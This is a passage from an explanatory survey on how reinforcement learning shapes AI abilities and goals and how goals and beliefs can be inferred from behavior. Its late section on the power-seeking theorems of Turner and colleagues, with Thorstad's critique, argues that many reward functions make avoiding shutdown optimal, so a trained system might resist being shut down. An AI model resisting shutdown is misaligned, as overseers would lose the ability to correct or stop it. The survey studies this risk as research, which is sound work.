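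Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time, and one with a 4.6% chance still does so about 5% of the time. After examining the agent's searches and reasoning, Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the change as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, with the main difference being how the agent used what it found.

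*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, reports a larger effect. Databricks used RL to train search agents from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model much larger than those above. One agent wrote reports on biomedical questions, and the researchers measured the best score among k reports. After three rounds of training, the best of two reports scored higher than the best of 16 from the base model. The trained agent did better at every k tested, but 16 attempts may be too few to see a base model overtake a trained one, which Yue and colleagues often saw only at much larger k.

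For another KARL agent, which had to identify a person or thing from several clues, the researchers tracked questions from the training set that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. These questions were left out of training, but after RL the agent solved 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. The base model would have solved some of them too if it had tried again. A model with a 5% success rate on a question fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and then has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. A second set of attempts from the base model would show how much of the 37.2% this explains.

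The length of training may also matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite a 2025 study, ProRL, which found that long RL runs can let a model solve problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training continued, but their run lasted only 450 steps. The training that precedes RL seems to matter too. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model could raise pass@k at large k as well as small, whereas supervised training followed by RL tended only to concentrate the model's answers.

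### It depends on where the model starts

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* tries to reconcile these results by proposing that the effect of RL depends on two properties of the base model. The first is whether complete solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. The second is whether the model can carry out each skill a solution needs separately when told to, which Qu scores by the weakest of those skills. Together they give three regimes, shown here with results for Qwen3-1.7B on the string problems.

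| Regime | What the base model has | Training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-limited | Lacks at least one skill | One operation | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Composition-limited | Has the skills but almost never a full solution | Both operations, separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Amplification | Already finds full solutions | Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |

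The studies by Yue and colleagues and by Du and colleagues mostly fall under amplification, where RL makes existing solutions more frequent. Yuan and colleagues worked in the composition-limited regime, where RL can produce something new if the model succeeds at least once. In the acquisition-limited regime, a model needs more pretraining or demonstrations before RL can help.

Qu's experiments support the first property much better than the second. They covered 18 versions of three small models. RL improved all nine versions that had already solved at least one test problem, but only one of the nine that had solved none, a Gemma model with rare successes on its training problems. Testing the separate skills was less informative. Versions trained on one operation and then on 300 combined examples still scored almost zero on the other operation by itself. Yet they used it correctly within some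 full solutions, and RL raised their success rates from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring separate skills is a better predictor than pass@k.

Li and Liu instead base the distinction on a model's accessible support, meaning the behaviors it can produce within a practical budget. Post-training that makes these behaviors more frequent is elicitation, and post-training that adds to them is creation. They describe four cases: behavior the model already produces readily, rare behavior that repeated sampling finds, behavior that requires a series of unlikely steps, and behavior outside the model's support altogether. The middle two roughly match Qu's amplification and composition-limited regimes.

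Li and Liu's account places less weight on RL itself. Demonstrations can create an ability if they contain solutions the model would not have found, as with the model that copied DeepSeek-R1. RL that stays close to the base model may only bring out existing abilities, while RL combined with search or tools may create new ones. This helps explain why imitation helped when the examples came from a stronger model and hurt when they followed a narrow template. But Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, and its boundary depends on how many attempts the model gets. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach given a million attempts, but not given 100.

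### What pass@k can establish

If a base model solves a problem by sound reasoning within 64 attempts, RL wasn't needed to make the solution possible. Failing all 64 attempts is weaker evidence that RL was needed, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero and would eventually write almost any solution if given unlimited attempts. Zhai and colleagues define a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. By that standard, RL would almost never count as teaching a new ability.

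Lucky guesses can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems the base model had solved, and for four of six the RL-trained model had solved. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, though the sample is tiny. Programming problems are a better test because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks, and the base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too.

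Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are. A higher temperature usually gives more varied attempts, which help at large k. RL tends to make answers less varied, so using the same temperature for both models may favor the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, it scored slightly higher but still below the base model. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature. The wording of the prompt can also hide abilities, as critics of the random-reward experiments found with Qwen.

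A more basic problem is that pass@k measures success only on whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so pass@k would be close to zero at any practical k. If RL raises the success rate of every step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL has only amplified what the model could already do at each step, but it has made the whole task possible in practice. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether one considers the steps or the task. The network trained by Abdulsalam and colleagues went beyond this kind of amplification by also learning to merge steps, but it still built these shortcuts from rules it had learned in pretraining.

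There is good evidence, at least in controlled tasks, that RL can teach a model to combine its existing skills in new ways, but poor evidence that RL alone can teach a basic skill the model lacks. More pretraining or better demonstrations seem to be more reliable ways to add missing knowledge and skills. RL helps most when a model has the component skills but seldom combines them, and the model has more to gain if it already performs the separate steps fairly reliably.

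It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest models of 2026, because most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. KARL comes closest to those models. When it combined ten parallel attempts into one answer, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models Databricks compared, on the company's own set of search tasks. A larger model can probably produce more full solutions before RL, which favors amplification. But developers also choose harder and longer tasks for it, where success depends on combining many steps. Outsiders can't easily check which effect is stronger, because pass@k comparisons require sampling the model from before RL, which leading companies generally don't release.

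## What does the objective contribute, and can its share be measured?

Most of the experiments so far gave an agent some knowledge in advance and measured how much it helped. The best evidence of how much the objective can contribute comes from board games, where programs reached superhuman play from the rules and a reward for winning, without studying any human games.

### Mastery from self-play

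AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Before each move in training, the program simulated 800 continuations, favoring moves that the network rated highly and that the search had tried less often. The share of simulations that began with each move gave an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce

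(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities toward those the search preferred. The next search then starts from a better network.

AlphaZero passed the chess rating of Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. Its training ran for nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialized processors. During that time, it independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

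AlphaZero did all this with a perfect world model. Its developers gave it the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after every simulated move and to score finished games. The rules left only the opponent's choices open, and in training AlphaZero played itself. It had to learn which positions tend to lead to wins and which moves are worth searching. The rules settle these questions in principle, but no computer can follow every line of play to the end. The answers also depend on the goal. If the aim of chess changed to losing, the pieces would still move the same way, but the network's estimates would be of little use.

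Self-play also avoids the long wait for a first success. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. The result of a game between equal players provides a full bit of information, and the players stay equal because both improve together. The Minecraft agent that started from random weights had neither advantage.

A later program, MuZero, was not given the rules. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it learned a model that predicts the reward, the choice of move and the value of a position, and it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. An agent can therefore acquire a world model while pursuing a reward, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. But the resulting skill can be narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's method learned three games, but a network trained on shogi can't play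 Go well.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that something similar could happen in the world at large. It hypothesizes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it serve to maximize reward. A squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are and mislead would-be thieves. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness might have to learn to handle utensils and persuade children to make less mess.

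Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward in a rich environment can produce many abilities that are not rewarded directly. The hypothesis would be trivial if it allowed a tailor-made reward for each ability, such as a reward for naming objects correctly. They also conjecture that a good enough agent could learn these abilities by trial and error. They accept that some knowledge must precede learning, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

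A critical article on the technology site TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it rests on repeated assertion rather than specific evidence. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to using a single number as the reward. A more practical problem is that a reward can define a task without being enough to solve it in a feasible time. The Minecraft agent in the earlier evidence on exploration had a good reward and a rich environment but still learned almost nothing.

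The particular objective also matters less to the thesis than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues expect a squirrel that maximized survival time or minimized pain to develop much the same perception and movement as one that minimized hunger. If they are right, these abilities come from pursuing *some* demanding reward in a complicated world, and the choice of reward mainly determines what the agent uses them for.

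In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) still suggest that optimizing a single reward very effectively might produce broad intelligence. But they now acknowledge that earlier RL agents never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems, whereas training on human data gave language models a wide range of skills. They worry that human data is running out and can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of the agent's advice.

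This version allows for a good deal of prior knowledge. Their main example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through RL. They also suggest that agents build world models, so that a health assistant could predict how recommending a gym would affect someone's sleep before making the recommendation.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the more radical proposal of using reward during pretraining itself. They argue that predicting human text teaches a model superficial patterns that later RL may not be able to undo. To test the idea, they trained agents to play Go on a 9×9 board. One learned by RL from scratch, and others first copied the games of 100 top players. The agent trained from scratch won every game against an agent that had only copied. Against agents that copied and then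 trained with RL, it won 66% of games when the penalty for departing from their original policy had a coefficient of 0.1, and 92% when the penalty was stronger, at 0.5.

The penalty may therefore explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues say that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could arrive at the same policy. In the Minecraft experiments, by contrast, the agent lost its useful skills when researchers removed the penalty. Prior knowledge hurts an agent that could have found something better by itself, and finding something better is unusually easy in Go.

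In natural language, with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, random typing would produce a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch is infeasible there. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, gradually making them harder, and only then moving to language. They would also keep factual knowledge in an external memory, separate from the network that reasons. The agent would still learn something useful before facing the hard task, but from rewards on easier tasks instead of from human text.

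### What reward and prediction each teach

Reward and prediction can lead a network to learn different things about the same environment. The 2026 study *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* tested this with a simulated turbofan, a type of jet engine. The simulator's hidden state has two parts, gradual wear and a layer of dirt called fouling. Fouling masks the wear in the sensor readings, and the agent's maintenance removes the fouling from time to time. The researchers had access to the true state, so they could check how much of it each network had learned.

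A network trained on reward with PPO, the model-free method mentioned earlier, tracked the fouling, which its policy had to react to, but discarded information about the underlying wear. A network trained on prediction with JEPA, the approach behind the robot system V-JEPA 2, recovered the wear better but did not track the fouling. The researchers then pretrained a network on prediction, froze it, and trained a policy on top of it with PPO. This policy did as well on the default reward as one trained entirely with PPO, and its frozen network contained more information about wear.

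Two agents can thus earn the same reward with different knowledge. An agent that has learned about wear might do better if its task later changed from keeping the engine clean to predicting when a part will fail. The result also makes it harder to separate the contributions of knowledge and reward, because the reward determined which knowledge the PPO network kept.

### Why there is usually no percentage

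Suppose an agent scores 1 if it has both good knowledge and the right objective, and 0 otherwise. Adding either factor first leaves the score at 0, and adding the other then raises it to 1. The factor added second therefore gets 100% of the credit and the first gets none, whichever order is used.

Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half the credit. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a fair way to divide a prize between two people who were both needed to win it, but here the 50% figure reflects the rule for dividing credit and would be the same for any two indispensable factors, however hard either was to obtain.

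The cloned agents in the Dreamer 4 experiment are a real example because they differed in whether they had the world model and whether they received a task label. The gain from having both was 80.6 percentage points for stone pickaxes and 16.9 for iron ones. The table shows how much of that gain each accounting method assigns to the world model.

| World model's share of the gain | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe |
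|---|---|---|
| Added before the task label | 37% | 1% |
| Added after the task label | 44% | 96% |
| Average of the two orders | 40% | 49% |

For stone pickaxes, each factor helped about as much with the other as without it, so the order in which they are added makes little difference and "about 40%" is a reasonable summary. For iron pickaxes, neither factor achieved much alone, so the world model's share could be almost anything depending on the order. A percentage is meaningful only to the extent that the separate contributions add up to the total, which they often don't on harder tasks.

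The objective's measured contribution also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a well-informed agent scores 100 when it pursues the task, 0 when it acts at random and −100 when it pursues the opposite result. The right objective adds 100 points compared with no objective, but 200 compared with the opposite one. An ignorant agent might score about 0 whatever its objective. In this example, knowledge determines how far the score is from zero (the agent's competence) and the objective determines whether it is positive or negative (the agent's direction), so no single percentage can cover both.

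The result also depends on which agents one compares. If they all share a reward and differ in what they learned beforehand, as in most of the Minecraft experiments, prior learning will seem to explain nearly everything. In the maze experiment by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, most of the 100 agents could navigate, so differences in their internal goals explained which object they approached. Both results describe variation within a group of agents, and neither can be converted into a share of one agent's behavior.

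### How fully does a model use its abilities?

Instead of dividing up the credit, one can ask whether an agent does as well as its abilities allow. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R_random] ) / ( E[R_full] − E[R_random] ).

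Here E[R_π] is the agent's average score, E[R_random] is the score from acting at random, and E[R_full] is the best score possible given the agent's abilities. A value of 1 means the agent fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one test, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks have random heights between 5 and 10 cm, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that was less accurate at measuring, and could average only 16.2 cm, would score 1 with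 the same towers.

To estimate E[R_full], the researchers tested each skill separately. They asked a model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size on every block and always picked the two that seemed tallest. They treated three other tasks in the same way:

- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
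- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers while random errors and irrelevant text interfere.
- **Combined task:** measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though both seemed to fall slightly short on the tower-height and combined tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so they scored lower. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across the four tasks.

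Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Long inputs didn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when told to "really go for it", but it still performed well below the level its measured skills allowed.

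The measure can't fully separate skill from effort, because the separate tests of skill also require some effort. A model that was equally careless in the small task and the large one would appear to be fully goal-directed. A low score may also occur because the model is bad at combining skills, or because its training favored short answers and so encouraged it to stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the instructed goal, so a model that scored poorly might have been pursuing another goal effectively.

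### Judging an agent by its own map

Everitt and colleagues took a model's skills into account, but an agent can also fail because it is mistaken about the situation in front of it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to account for such mistakes by reading the agent's beliefs from its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15×15 squares toward a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, so any mistake about the layout was not due to missing information.

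The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity and a square's coordinates whether that square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. Repeating this for every square gave a map that was about 70% to 75% accurate. They then worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with what the agent did.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on that map. That share was 88.4% in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in full mazes, where the agent made the most errors. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the agent's failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

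The decoded map may not show what the agent believes, because it predicted the agent's moves less well than the real grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were optimal in the real grid. The researchers suggest the decoded map did worse because they reduced blurred estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions to a single square each. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

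It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from an altered grid, its choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, changed a model's moves by overwriting its internal record of a Rubik's Cube.

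Another test shows how hard it can be to separate beliefs from goals. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids. The agent picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it toward the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. It might have believed the key would help, or it might have acquired a tendency to collect keys for their own sake. The measure can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the instructed goal as the agent's actual goal, and inferring an unknown goal is harder.

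### Choices that hardly depend on the objective

Sometimes one can predict an agent's choice without knowing its goal. An agent in a corridor must go left, where there is one room, or right, where there are three. It can't come back, and it stays in the room it chooses. Suppose the reward for each room is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With n rooms on the right, the probability is n/(n + 1).

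The map predicts the agent's direction far better than its destination. If there are 999 rooms on the right and one on the left, and each is equally likely to be the goal, the agent should go right 99.9% of the time. Knowing its objective then adds only about 0.01 bits of information about that first choice. Identifying its destination takes about 10 bits, all of which come from the objective. The objective's contribution therefore depends on which part of the agent's behavior is measured, and can range from negligible to decisive.

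*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalized this reasoning by dropping the assumption of independent random rewards and considering every way of reassigning a given set of rewards to the states. If the four rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. The left room has the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18.

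Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time. That average depends only on the pattern the agent eventually settles into, such as staying in one room or going around a loop. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. Suppose also that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor D over D′ as favor D′ over D.

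The proof pairs each rearrangement that favors D′ with one that favors D, obtained by making the swaps, so at least as many favor D as D′. The theorem matters for AI safety because designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in other states instead, at least half of the rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three quarters for a small example with three other places to stay. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

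Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

V*(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. States with more options usually have more power, and moving toward them is often optimal. However, the paper gives an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

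These results assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, rewards that depend only on the state, and an exactly optimal policy, which trained networks rarely learn. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend to learned policies but did not prove it. The follow-up extends the theory to decision-makers that aren't optimal. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover how much power an agent would seek or how that would affect others.

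Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the count depends too much on how one describes the environment. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best under most reward functions. In the corridor, dividing the left room into ten states that differ only in the number of sheep counted would reduce the probability that going right is best from 3/4 to 3/13. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all ten about equally, but then the rewards would no longer be independent, and a count that treats every rearrangement of them alike could not be used to predict what the agent will do.

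Thorstad also objects that an actual agent acts on its own values, not on what most rearrangements of those values would favor. An agent that values being shut down will allow it. Predicting what trained networks will do therefore requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, and training doesn't assign rewards to states at random. In the colored mazes, for example, the agents' preferences followed the color or shape of the object that had earned them reward. Developers also choose rewards deliberately, as Turner and colleagues point out, and may train a system to accept being shut down. The theorem is more useful as a warning about goals that training leaves unspecified. If training could leave a system with any of many goals, and most of them require it to keep running, an observer can expect the system to resist shutdown without knowing which goal it has.

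## Can goals and beliefs be told apart by watching behavior?

An observer usually has to infer a trained system's goal from its behavior. Someone who knows any two of the system's policy, world model and goal can infer a good deal about the third, but an outside observer often knows only the policy.

### Inferring goals from known beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that would make the observed policy a good one. If a driver pays a $4 toll to save 20 minutes, her time is worth at least $12 an hour to her. If she refuses when the toll rises to $6, it is worth at most $18 an hour. Her choices leave a range of possible goals, and watching her on other roads would narrow it. Her choices can't reveal the scale of her rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*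 (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers that ambiguity harmless, since it doesn't affect which outcomes she prefers.

People also make mistakes. Most modern methods allow for this by assuming that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value to her. Under this assumption, if the driver pays the toll on 88% of days, she values the toll road about 2 units more than the free one, because ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

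This assumption allows for random slips but not for systematic errors. Suppose the driver pays the $4 toll because she believes the toll road saves 20 minutes, when it really saves 5. Her choice shows only that her time is worth at least $12 an hour to her. A method that assumes she knows the true times will instead infer at least $48 an hour, mistaking her false belief for an unusual goal.

### Inferring beliefs from known goals

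Richens and colleagues work in the other direction. They consider an agent that accepts goals with several steps and does reasonably well at all of them up to some length. To find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, they give the agent a task that it can complete in either of two ways:

- start with action a, then try the transition N times and reach s′ at most k times
- start with a different action b, then try the transition N times and reach s′ more than k times

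The agent's first action shows which option it is attempting. Raising k makes the "at most k" option easier and the other harder, so at some value k* the agent switches to "at most k". The estimate of p is k*/N.

For example, suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes and N is 10. The chance of at most 6 openings in 10 pushes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. An agent that knows how often the door opens will choose "more than k" until k reaches 7, then switch to "at most k", which gives an estimate of 0.7. The agent never has to push the door during the test, because only its choice of first action matters.

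The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that it achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent, the error for the door is at most 0.145 with 10 tries and at most 0.046 with 100. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.9), the error is still at most 0.145 with 100 tries. The policies of agents that can handle long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about their surroundings, even if the agents often fail. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

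In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the transition probabilities from agents trained on random experience. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals became longer. For agents with only 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15, presumably because they had learned less about the environment. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still worked on average.

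The result barely applies to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent has to light a lamp on its next move and can press either of two buttons. Pressing the left one is optimal whether both buttons work 90% of the time or both work 10% of the time. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, so its choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow that range from the agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal for every one-step goal.

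The theorem also recovers the true dynamics, so it can't by itself reveal a false belief. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model, correct or not, as long as the agent plans nearly optimally according to that model. But the procedure relies on the agent pursuing the goals it receives. If an agent's internal goal includes pushing doors for its own sake, its choices will suggest strange beliefs about the door, just as the driver's false belief suggested a strange goal.

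### When both are unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing how well someone plans. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on the reward function, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Here are four explanations of a driver who always pays $4 for the road that saves 5 minutes.

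| How she plans | What her time is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route, with correct beliefs | At least $48 an hour |
| Picks the best route, but believes it saves 20 minutes | At least $12 an hour |
| Picks the worst route by her own standards, with correct beliefs | Less than $48 an hour |
| Takes the toll road whatever she wants | Anything |

The last row works for any policy and any reward, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The third row also generalizes. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, so every explanation has a counterpart with the opposite goal.

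Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so further observation can't help. Choosing the wrong explanation could have serious practical consequences. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function, consistent with the observed behavior, under which the helper's regret (the value lost by not acting optimally) is at least half of the worst possible regret.

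Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't identify the right planner and reward. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and a reward together produce the policy with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Two explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy. One is the planner that ignores rewards, which a short program can build by copying the policy. The other is a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. A realistic explanation has to specify a person's biases and wants separately, which they argue takes more information. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus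 signs, so simplicity can't rule that out either.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that it won't be the shortest in reasonable languages.

They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions, beyond what observation provides, about how people plan or what they want. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For an AI system, the training process provides further clues. For instance, it would be surprising if RL produced an agent that always chose the worst option by its own standards. This helps rule out the third row of the table, but it helps much less in separating the first row from the second, because the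 driver plans sensibly in both.

### A bet on the weather

Decision theorists have a similar problem even with perfectly rational agents. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, a person's choices between bets reveal both her probabilities and her utilities. But this depends on a prize being worth the same to her whichever event occurs. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work within Savage's framework but let utility depend on events, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

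Suppose a woman considers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains exactly as good as one that pays $3 if it stays dry. Let P be her probability for each kind of weather and u the value of a dollar to her in that weather. For small sums, her indifference means that

P(rain) · u(rain) = 3 · P(dry) · u(dry).

Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning $1 if it rains and $3 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the chance of rain is 75%. But perhaps she needs money more when it rains, because she has to take a taxi. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her then, her probability of rain is 50%, and if it is worth nine times as much, her probability is 25%. She would make the same choices between small bets on the weather in all three cases, because those choices depend only on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar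 in it. Similarly, an AI agent that avoids a risky command may think a crash is likely, or may think it is unlikely but very bad.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) removes the ambiguity by adding a second set of preferences, between lotteries that assign stated probabilities to combinations of weather and prize, such as a 50% chance of rain with $1. Because the lotteries state the probabilities, these preferences reveal how much the woman values money in each kind of weather, and the original bets then reveal her own probabilities. Nobody can offer a real bettor a 50% chance of rain, though, so in practice she would have to say what she would choose.

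### Predicting behavior in a new setting

An observer may be able to predict what a system will do next by narrowing down its beliefs, without identifying them exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far such prediction is possible for an agent that maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The paper assumes that the agent's world model is causal, meaning that it also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the environment.

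Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize the share of patients who end up healthy. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. The AI will now treat patients who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to this level. Which treatment will it choose?

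The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though A seems the obvious choice. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond at this level of blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It could expect treatment A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage it expects from A therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

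In general, if z is the level of blood pressure that the drug sets, the advantage of A is at least

P_A(healthy and z) − P_B(healthy and z) − (1 − P(z)),

where P(z) is the share of patients in the training data who already had that level. If that share were 80% instead of 40%, and the treatments worked as before, the lowest possible advantage would be 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. So old behavior is a good guide when the new situation was already common in training.

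The table shows how the bounds in the original example change with the observer's assumptions. Each figure is the lowest advantage the AI might expect from a treatment. A positive figure would rule out the alternative.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the training data | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
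| Its beliefs match, but it pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its beliefs match, but blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

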